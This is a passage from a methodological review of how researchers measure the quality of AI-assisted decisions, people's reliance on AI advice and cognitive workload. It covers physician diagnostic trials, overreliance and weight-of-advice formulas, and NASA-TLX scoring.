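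A more practical objection is that people bring useful knowledge to their decisions. A frequent flyer may know which airports run late in winter. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who relies on such knowledge is also grading people on whether their background beliefs match the researcher's data. They suggest collecting each person's own prediction first and treating it as part of the signal, so that the person then decides whether to follow that prediction or the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes this approach and measures decision quality as the gap between a person's expected score and that of a rational decision-maker. The method still needs a correct answer for each case, so it works for diagnoses and flights but not for Maya's case.

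The full standard is reasonable when researchers want to claim that people are biased, but it is too demanding for most everyday decisions, though parts of it still help. Researchers often don't need exact probabilities. For example, if every sensible estimate of the chance of a delay falls between 5% and 20%, booking is the right choice under the payoffs above. Researchers can also check a decision against the person's own aims. If Maya says she could not afford a higher rent, then signs the lease on flat A without noticing a clause that allows rent increases, she has made a mistake by her own standard, even if the landlord never raises the rent.

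Artificial tasks are at the opposite extreme, because the researchers set every payoff. In *The Forest for the Trees* (Szőcs, Zhou and Wu, 2025), 97 people chose colours for eight squares, which also determined the colours of four surrounding rectangles. A hidden formula assigned points to each of the 256 possible patterns. One group received AI advice about the rectangles (the overall pattern) and another about particular squares. Because the researchers knew every pattern's value, they could make the two kinds of advice equally valuable in advance. Each kind narrowed the 256 patterns to 16. People improved more with advice about the overall pattern, though the groups had also differed by chance before any advice appeared. Few real decisions allow such control, and it is hard to know how far this result applies to them.

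### Expert panels

When a case has several reasonable plans, scoring doctors against a single correct one would mark some good decisions wrong. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of a lung, which may well be cancer. A patient who probably won't come back might need a biopsy at once, while one whose health system can ensure follow-up could have it later. A different kind of scan might suit someone who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeated scans might be enough for someone with a short life expectancy.

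The most direct solution is to have experts judge the answers. They can do this beforehand if the options are fixed, as in the sepsis experiment. If participants answer in their own words, the experts have to judge the answers afterwards, ideally without knowing which participants had AI support.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had three family physicians judge whether doctors' diagnoses were correct, and took the majority verdict. Thirteen doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of these an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

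The researchers had decided in advance to score each doctor's full list of possible diagnoses, because that list guides which tests a doctor orders next. But a tool that displays its own list makes it easy for doctors to fill the remaining places in theirs. When only the first diagnosis counted, doctors scored 57% with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up. One author works for the company that makes the tool.

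Experts can also compare two answers directly. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a cardiology trial in which three specialists preferred assessments made with an AI 46.7% of the time and those by cardiologists alone 32.7% of the time. These preferences rank the answers but don't show whether either was good enough to act on. Panel members can also only reward what they recognise as right, so if their profession shares a mistaken belief, they will mark down an answer that avoids it.

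### Rubrics and the physicians' trials

A rubric lists what earns points, which makes judging more consistent and gives credit for the reasoning behind an answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used one in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the best-known trial of a chatbot as a diagnostic aid.

In a late 2023 trial, 50 American physicians each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The other half used only the normal resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

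For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The points were:

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings in favour of each | 6 |
| Findings against each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Two graders scored each case without knowing the physician's group, and discussed any case where their scores differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

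The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 made no difference. The results for the final diagnosis were even less certain. The odds of an at least partly correct diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0). Physicians with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case, but this could also have been chance.

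GPT-4 alone scored 92%, a result that drew attention, in three runs through the six cases with a prompt the researchers had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot once or never. The trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

The rubric may explain part of the gap. Twelve of the 19 points are for written findings, and only two are for the final diagnosis. A physician who recognises the disease but writes little can score below one who argues carefully for the wrong disease, while a chatbot can easily earn points by listing many findings. The rubric is a sensible way to grade reasoning, but a poor guide to how many patients would get the right diagnosis.

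Everett and colleagues reused the cases and the rubric a year later with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with the clinician's, and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did well whether they saw its output before or after answering.

The new design may not be the only reason for the better result, because other things had also changed. A facilitator showed participants how to paste the whole case into the chat, which removed much of the difficulty of prompting. Participants also had more experience with AI, and different people graded the answers. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to the ordinary chatbot or the collaborative one could show whether the design itself improved the result.

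Everett and colleagues also scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, since those are what affect a patient. On these four points, clinicians who used the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who used it second, although the total scores did not differ significantly. Among those who used it second, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. An average alone would not have shown that some answers got worse.

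A second opinion from an AI is worth less than it seems if the AI has already seen the clinician's answer. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it received the clinician's answer first. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses that clinicians typically gave in only 3% of cases.

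*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* extended the method to treatment decisions such as the lung nodule case. Experts wrote the rubrics through a Delphi process, in which they revise their views over several rounds until they largely agree. The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 and revealed each case in stages. Physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

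Longer answers tended to score higher, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. This adjustment may understate the gain, since an answer can be longer because it contains more good ideas. But the rubric did not penalise wrong answers, so physicians could list every idea with little risk to their scores. Graders also rated possible harm separately, and found a risk of severe harm in similar shares of responses with GPT-4 (7.7%) and without it (7.5%).

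*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) notes that the different results for diagnosis and treatment could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger effect in a trial in Pakistan with 58 physicians who had all taken a course on AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, on the same kind of rubric that Goh and colleagues used. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

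The course can't explain that difference, because both groups had taken it. The low starting score left more room for help, but comparing it with the 74% in the American trial is risky because the physicians, graders and conditions all differed. LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial, reports that physicians beat the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or context that it had missed. Those cases are a reason to find out how serious the model's misses were before removing the physicians on the basis of its higher average rubric score.

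### Scenarios with a planted flaw

Researchers can plant a mistake and check whether participants catch it, instead of grading the whole answer. Because the researchers know where the mistake is, scoring is simple even when the rest of the decision has no right answer. Zhang and colleagues used a planted mistake in their study with airline pilots.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half received GPT-4o's real recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Consulting the AI was optional, but the group given errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did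 equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled. As Sánchez notes, it doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group. It is also little help in estimating how much harm to expect in practice, where errors are presumably rarer. Rarer errors would do less total damage, though people may stop looking for them.

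Planting flaws in the AI's advice tests only for the mistakes that researchers thought to plant. A design that makes people suspicious of everything will do well on such a test, because a participant who rejected all the advice would get a perfect score. The study therefore also needs cases in which the advice is sound and rejecting it lowers the score.

### Measurable properties of the result

Researchers can sometimes use a measurable property of a decision as a proxy for its quality, without asking anyone whether the decision was good. Reicherts and colleagues, for example, used portfolio diversification in their investment study. A proxy's value depends on how closely it corresponds to what people want.

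Breast screening shows how researchers can test that connection. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group was not clearly worse off. The trial did not measure deaths, which screening is meant to prevent.

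A proxy can also fail badly. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on each patient as a proxy for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that measured illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm had predicted spending accurately, and in a study that used the same proxy to score doctors, they would have scored higher for making the same error.

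### Confidence and satisfaction

Ratings are easy to collect and can show whether people would use a tool at all, but they are a weak measure of whether it helped them decide. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 96% of clinicians who saw the AI first and 98% of those who saw it second enjoyed working with it. Nearly everyone in both groups also agreed that it had raised their confidence in their diagnoses. These ratings were too close to the maximum to reveal a difference between the designs, even though the groups' final diagnoses and next steps did differ in quality. The participants had also volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably already liked it.

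People's reports about their own behaviour can be wrong as well. In the study by Szőcs and colleagues, participants who received advice about the overall pattern reported following it more than the other group did, but their choices showed no such difference.

Confidence is more informative when researchers compare it with whether each decision was correct. A design that makes people more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong helps them know when to seek another opinion. If it raises confidence equally in both cases, people will be harder to correct when they are wrong.

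For a personal choice, such as which apartment to rent, satisfaction is closer to the real goal. But a renter's rating on the day she signs the lease mostly reflects how the decision felt, and a tool could raise it by flattering her. It would be better to ask her again after a winter of commuting, if the study can run that long.

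## Measuring reliance on the AI's advice

Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray, sees that the AI's answer is "fracture", and answers "fracture" too. She may have accepted the AI's answer, or she may have spotted the break herself. Her final answer is the same either way, so a study that records only final answers cannot measure how much she relied on the AI.

### Answering before seeing the advice

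Most studies therefore record the person's own answer, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. This procedure, called the judge-advisor system, comes from research on how people take advice from each other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers adopted it, with a surge of studies around 2020. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used some version of it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also measured people's confidence before and after the advice, which can show whether the advice makes people more confident in their answers without changing them.

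Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice has a drawback. It is a form of cognitive forcing and changes how they treat the advice, so a study that adds this step to a plain recommendation no longer tests the recommendation alone.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, compared student teachers at a Chinese university who answered before seeing an AI's advice with others who saw it immediately. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was flawed, those who answered first got both parts right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice immediately. When the advice was sound, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due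 to chance. A study that makes everyone answer first will probably underestimate the harm bad advice does in a tool that shows it immediately.

Yan could not tell whether people who saw the advice straight away had changed their minds, because they had not given a first answer. Among people who answered first, flawed advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10.3% of cases, and sound advice turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.5%. However, the behaviour of people who saw the advice straight away is closer to what happens with most real tools.

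Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the first answers in a separate session. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI. The gap makes people less likely to remember and defend their first estimate. However, people rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the apparent effect of the AI will be noise.

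*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists two other arrangements, in which advice appears on request or after a delay. Advice on request makes reliance harder to measure, because people tend to ask when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. People who could ask for the AI's answer did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, but probably not because asking made them more trusting.

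### Rates for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose Lena judges 30 X-rays alone, then sees the AI's answers and can change her own. They agree on 20 at first and disagree on 10:

| Lena's first answer | AI's answer | X-rays | Lena's final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 |

Researchers calculate several rates from counts like these. The overreliance and underreliance formulas below are the usual ones, as in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), and the two "relative" measures follow *To Err Is AI!* (2024).

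| Measure | Formula | Lena's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's / all decisions | 26/30 = 87% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 6/10 = 60% |
| Overreliance | Wrong final answers when the AI is wrong / all wrong AI answers | 6/8 = 75% |
| Underreliance | Wrong final answers when the AI is right / all right AI answers | 2/22 = 9% |
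| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer / cases where only the AI was right at first | 4/6 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first | 2/4 = 50% |

Agreement rate can overstate reliance because it includes cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. Lena agreed with the AI 87% of the time, but her answers would have matched 67% of the time without it. The switch fraction is calculated only from cases where her initial answer differed from the AI's. It doesn't separate switches to correct answers from switches to wrong ones.

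The usual overreliance rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because it includes four X-rays that Lena had misread before she saw any advice. With the AI switched off, her "overreliance" would still be 50%. In the review, 10 studies counted mistakes shared by the person and the AI as overreliance, and another 10 looked only at cases where either the person or the AI was right at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the reason for leaving shared mistakes out: if the first answer and the advice agree, researchers cannot infer reliance from the final answer.

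The denominators vary too. The AI led Lena into a new mistake twice, which is 50% of the four cases where only she was right. Yan calculates "harmful changes" as a share of all AI mistakes, which gives two out of eight, or 25%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints a formula for overreliance that divides by the number of disagreements, which gives two out of ten, or 20%. The same 30 decisions can therefore produce a figure of 75%, 50%, 25% or 20%, so rates from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

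The choice can even reverse a result. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people matched faces with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photos, and in the other, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Measured as a share of all decisions, overreliance was lower when advice came only after a disagreement (0.9%) than when it came immediately (2.12%).

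But in a further 1.92% of decisions in the disagreement condition, people made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so they never saw its advice. Similar mistakes with immediate advice are already included in the 2.12%, because nobody knows what those people would have answered alone. Kokje and colleagues point out that if the shared mistakes are counted, people agreed with a wrong AI more often in the disagreement condition (2.82% against 2.12%). People in that condition also rejected correct AI answers less often (4.01% against 5.58%), and overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

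A study should also report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always argued for whichever of two options the person had not chosen. When the researchers presented the AI as socially intelligent, people who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 39.4% of the time, up from 26.3% with a neutral presentation. That increase alone would look like better reliance, but people who had started out right also switched more often, 32.3% of the time instead of 24.2%. Since people started out right in nearly two-thirds of the decisions, the additional correct and incorrect switches roughly cancelled out.

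### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

People can move part of the way toward a number, so researchers who study estimates measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose Maya guesses that heating flat B will cost $80 a month. The AI's estimate is $120, and she settles on $90. Her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. A negative value would mean she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 that she went past it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would give Maya a score of 4.

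*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a person's final estimate may be close to the AI's because they moved a long way toward it or because they started there. Weight of advice distinguishes these cases, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had estimated $81 and Maya had moved from $80 to $85 because she remembered the old windows, her weight of advice would be 5, and a few such values can distort an average. If the AI's estimate and the first estimate are identical, the formula divides by zero. In their speed-dating experiment, Ahn and colleagues left out cases where the first prediction was already close to the AI's.

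Some researchers also replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. It would also have hidden the erratic revisions that feedback caused in Ahn and colleagues' experiment. An alternative formula always gives a value between 0 and 1:

distance moved / (distance moved + remaining distance to the advice)

This formula ignores direction, though. Maya scores 0.25 whether she moves from $80 to $90 or distrusts the AI and drops to $60.

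The best weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, and the AI's estimates are *r* times as precise as the person's (precision is one divided by the variance of the errors), the person should give the advice a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*). This weight is 0.5 when the two are equally precise and 0.75 when the AI is three times as precise. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average, which would be the best weight if the advice were less than half as precise as their own estimates. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' own study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their first estimate, and more under time pressure.

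Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. A value of 0.5 could mean that every participant moved halfway towards the AI's advice, or that half ignored it and half copied it.

### Two failures in one rate

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues object that the usual rates judge each decision in hindsight. If Lena knows that the AI is right 90% of the time when they disagree about a clear X-ray, she should follow it every time, but the usual formula will count one in ten of those decisions as overreliance.

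They also point to a contradiction in the literature. People with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But studies that find this often trace most of the loss to people accepting bad advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Both findings make sense if people follow the AI in the wrong cases. The usual rates don't separate that failure from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.

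To separate the two, Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected score.
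- The best score at the person's reliance level is what the same rational decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The possible gain is the benchmark minus the baseline. The two losses are fractions of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) / possible gain

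Reliance loss is the score people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the score they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The scores can come from any scoring rule.

### An example with 100 disagreements

Suppose Lena and the AI disagree about 100 X-rays, of which 50 are clear and 50 are blurred. She can easily tell which are which. The AI is right about 90% of the clear ones and 30% of the blurred ones. Each X-ray has only two possible answers, so Lena is right whenever the AI is wrong.

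| Strategy | Clear X-rays where she follows the AI | Blurred X-rays where she follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Follow the AI only on clear X-rays | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| What Lena does | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Best way to follow the AI 70 times | 50 | 20 | 72 |

Lena gets 37 of the clear X-rays right (36 by following the AI and 1 by overruling it) and 23 of the blurred ones (9 by following it and 14 by overruling it). The baseline is 60 and the benchmark is 80, so the possible gain is 20. Her reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4, and her discrimination loss is (72 − 60)/20 = 0.6.

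Someone who always followed the AI would also get 60 right, but all of the loss would be reliance loss. That person needs to follow the AI less. Lena does too, but her bigger problem is that she overrules the AI on some clear X-rays and follows it on many blurred ones. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might not help her much, while a note that it is less accurate on blurred images could help a lot.

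Even perfect use of the available information doesn't bring the usual overreliance and underreliance rates to zero. The AI is wrong about 40 X-rays, and Lena follows it on 25 of them, so her overreliance is 62.5%. It is right about 60, and she overrules it on 15, so her underreliance is 25%. These rates instead suggest that her main problem is trusting the AI too much. But someone who used the best strategy and got 80 right would still have an overreliance rate of 12.5% and the same 25% underreliance rate as Lena.

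The example is easy because there are only two kinds of X-ray. In many experiments every case is unique, so researchers have to estimate what a rational person could have known. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate assumes that the outcome of each unique case could be known from the case itself, and the lower estimate groups similar cases.

Their main results use the upper estimate, so the benchmark again benefits from hindsight. For Lena, this would raise the benchmark from 80 to 100 and change the losses to 0.25 and 0.75. They report reaching the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, but the discrimination losses in their main results are probably too large.

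### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan had concluded that people did better, and accepted more of the AI's predictions, when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that people did worse than the AI alone in almost every condition. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by combining people's answers with the AI's. The experiment could rank the displays, but it was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

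It also explained more precisely why one display beat another. Telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting important words with a heatmap. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but discrimination loss was smaller when people knew the accuracy, meaning they were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from an American law school admission test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their scores, and the researchers suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations should therefore help people recognise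 the questions that the AI is likely to get wrong, since lowering their general trust in it would achieve little.

In the third experiment (Fogliato and colleagues, 2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought how much they relied on the AI closer to the right level, without helping them choose when to rely on it. This is the least certain of the three results, because people who saw the AI's prediction straight away never recorded an independent one, and the calculation needs a substitute for it.

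### People who blend their evidence with the AI's

The method assumes that people pick either their own answer or the AI's, which doesn't suit numerical estimates. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine the AI's evidence with their own before deciding. If Lena and the AI both relied on the same dark line on an X-ray, the AI's advice adds less than she might think, and she counts the line twice if she treats the advice as independent evidence. In the model, a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who makes this mistake, and trusting the AI slightly too little can partly correct for it.

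Kong and colleagues then used data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would. In a simulation, correcting this added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama, because Llama had little useful information to offer. The data contained too little overlap to show how well people allow for overlap.

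### Designs that give no recommendation

Measuring reliance requires an answer from the AI that the person could adopt. In some conditions of Lai and Tan's experiment, people saw explanations without the AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues left out these conditions because their definition of reliance did not apply.

When a design shows evidence but not the model's prediction, researchers can still compare that prediction with a person's final answer. If the two match, the evidence may have convinced the person, or they may have been going to give that answer anyway. Ma and colleagues' Analyzer, for instance, never named a category, so agreement with its underlying model is not reliance in the same sense as accepting a recommendation.

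If the AI suggests several options, researchers can record how close each decision was to any of them. In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues placed treatments on a grid of fluid volume and drugs that raise blood pressure, and coded each choice as one the AI had mentioned, one step away, or further off. With a single recommendation, the share of choices one step away from it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise could be due to chance. An accept-or-reject measure would have counted these neighbouring choices as rejections. Doctors will match an AI that mentions three treatments more often by luck than an AI that mentions one, because three treatments cover more of the grid. Researchers therefore need to know how often doctors choose the same treatments without the AI.

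When participants converse freely with a chatbot, researchers also have to decide what it recommended before they can measure reliance. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes coding ChatGPT transcripts for a final recommendation and calculating agreement only for conversations where coders could identify one.

These measures work least well when the AI comments on the user's own reasoning. Suppose Maya reads the AI's note about the rent clause, persuades the landlord to remove the clause, and takes flat A as she had planned. Her choice of flat hasn't changed, so her switch fraction is zero, even though the AI helped her get a much better lease.

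A researcher could instead plant a false comment, such as a warning about a clause that isn't in the lease, and record whether Maya checks it or acts on it. This would measure reliance on a single claim, but the result would be hard to compare with an overreliance rate for recommendations, because she could believe a false comment and still choose the right flat.

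## Measuring cognitive effort

A study that records only time can miss differences in cognitive effort. Suppose Maya and her brother each spend ten minutes comparing the same three flats with the same AI tool. Maya reads every lease closely and finishes tired. Her brother has rented for years, so he skims the leases and finds the task easy.

A researcher who wants to compare their effort could mean any of these:

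- Demand is the mental work that the task and the tool require.
- Invested effort is the mental work the person puts in.
- Felt effort is how hard that work seems to the person.

How demanding a task feels and how much effort a person invests in it often rise and fall together, but not always. Someone may find a decision demanding and simply guess, or work hard on an absorbing problem without noticing the strain. Reasoning support is meant to make people put more effort into the decision, while a confusing menu makes the tool more demanding without any benefit to them.

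Studies often blur these meanings. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of cognitive workload and no gold standard for measuring it. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) sampled 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found 22 terms for what the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures, including "workload", "cognitive load", "difficulty" and "effort".

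### NASA-TLX and how to score it

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland describe collecting ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. They kept the number of scales small so that people could fill in the form at work.

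NASA-TLX has since spread far beyond aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 review by Lee and colleagues that found NASA-TLX in 522 CHI papers between 2006 and 2024, including nearly 10% of CHI papers from 2024.

People fill in the questionnaire after a task, marking each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Here is how Maya might rate an hour of comparing flats:

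| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much mental and perceptual activity the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
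| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 240 | 15 | 810 |

The simpler score, known as Raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings: 240/6 = 40.

The original score is a weighted average. Maya sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it. Her weighted score is 810/15 = 54, much higher than her raw score because she gave high ratings to the scales she picked most often.

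The weights were supposed to reduce differences between people who mean different things by workload. Babaei and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that this benefit came from the averaging rather than the weights. The weights are also crude, because someone who chooses consistently will always give one scale a weight of 5 and another 0, even if all six matter about equally to them.

Most researchers now use Raw TLX, which is quicker. But *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) warns that the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases, so researchers need to report which one they used. Only 16 of the papers Babaei and colleagues sampled included this. Some researchers add the six ratings instead of averaging them, which would give Maya a score of 240 out of 600.

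### Criticisms of NASA-TLX

The most basic criticism of the total score is that it combines different things. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) quotes the developers' division of the scales, in which mental, physical and temporal demand concern what the task imposes on a person, while effort, frustration and performance concern how the person interacts with it. Two people could both score 40 even if one thought hard and felt calm while the other barely thought and felt frustrated.

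The performance scale is especially problematic in studies of decisions because it measures how well people believe they did. A design that makes them doubt their answers can raise their workload score without making them work harder. The Devil's Advocate in the news-sorting study by Ma and colleagues could have this effect. The scale also runs from good to poor while the other five run from low to high, so people may mark the wrong end.

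Averaging ratings assumes that a five-point step represents the same change in workload everywhere on the scale. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings instead follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Bolton and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2023 paper, *The mathematical meaninglessness of the NASA task load index*.

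Hart answered the criticism that the scales mix unlike things by arguing that they tend to rise and fall together, which shows that "they are all measuring some aspect of the same underlying entity". An experiment by Babaei and colleagues gives this some support. The six scales were reasonably consistent with each other, and mental demand and effort overlapped heavily with the rest. But if the scales overlap so much, it is less clear why people need to fill in all six.

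#### Shortened and altered versions

Many researchers don't use all six scales. Of the papers that Babaei and colleagues sampled, 14 described altered scales, mostly with a different number of points, and six compared workload using only some of the scales. In 20 papers, researchers compared the scales separately without calculating an overall score. In *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor lists inconsistent rounding and the lack of a standard scale design among the criticisms of the questionnaire.

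Leaving out a scale can be reasonable. For example, physical demand will be close to zero in almost any study of decisions made at a desk, so including it lowers everyone's score. Researchers can check beforehand whether a shorter version still works, as Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, set out to do for pilots training in simulators. But scores from a shorter version are not comparable with those from the full version. Without physical demand, Maya's raw score rises from 40 to 47, even though her hour with the listings was the same.

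#### Ratings given after the task

A rating given afterwards sums up the whole task in one judgement. Maya's hour may have included 50 easy minutes and ten very hard ones with a badly scanned lease. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates peak workload, average workload and the total accumulated over time. Ratings seem to reflect all three, in unknown proportions. The distinction matters to a designer because replacing the bad scan would greatly reduce the peak but might hardly change the average.

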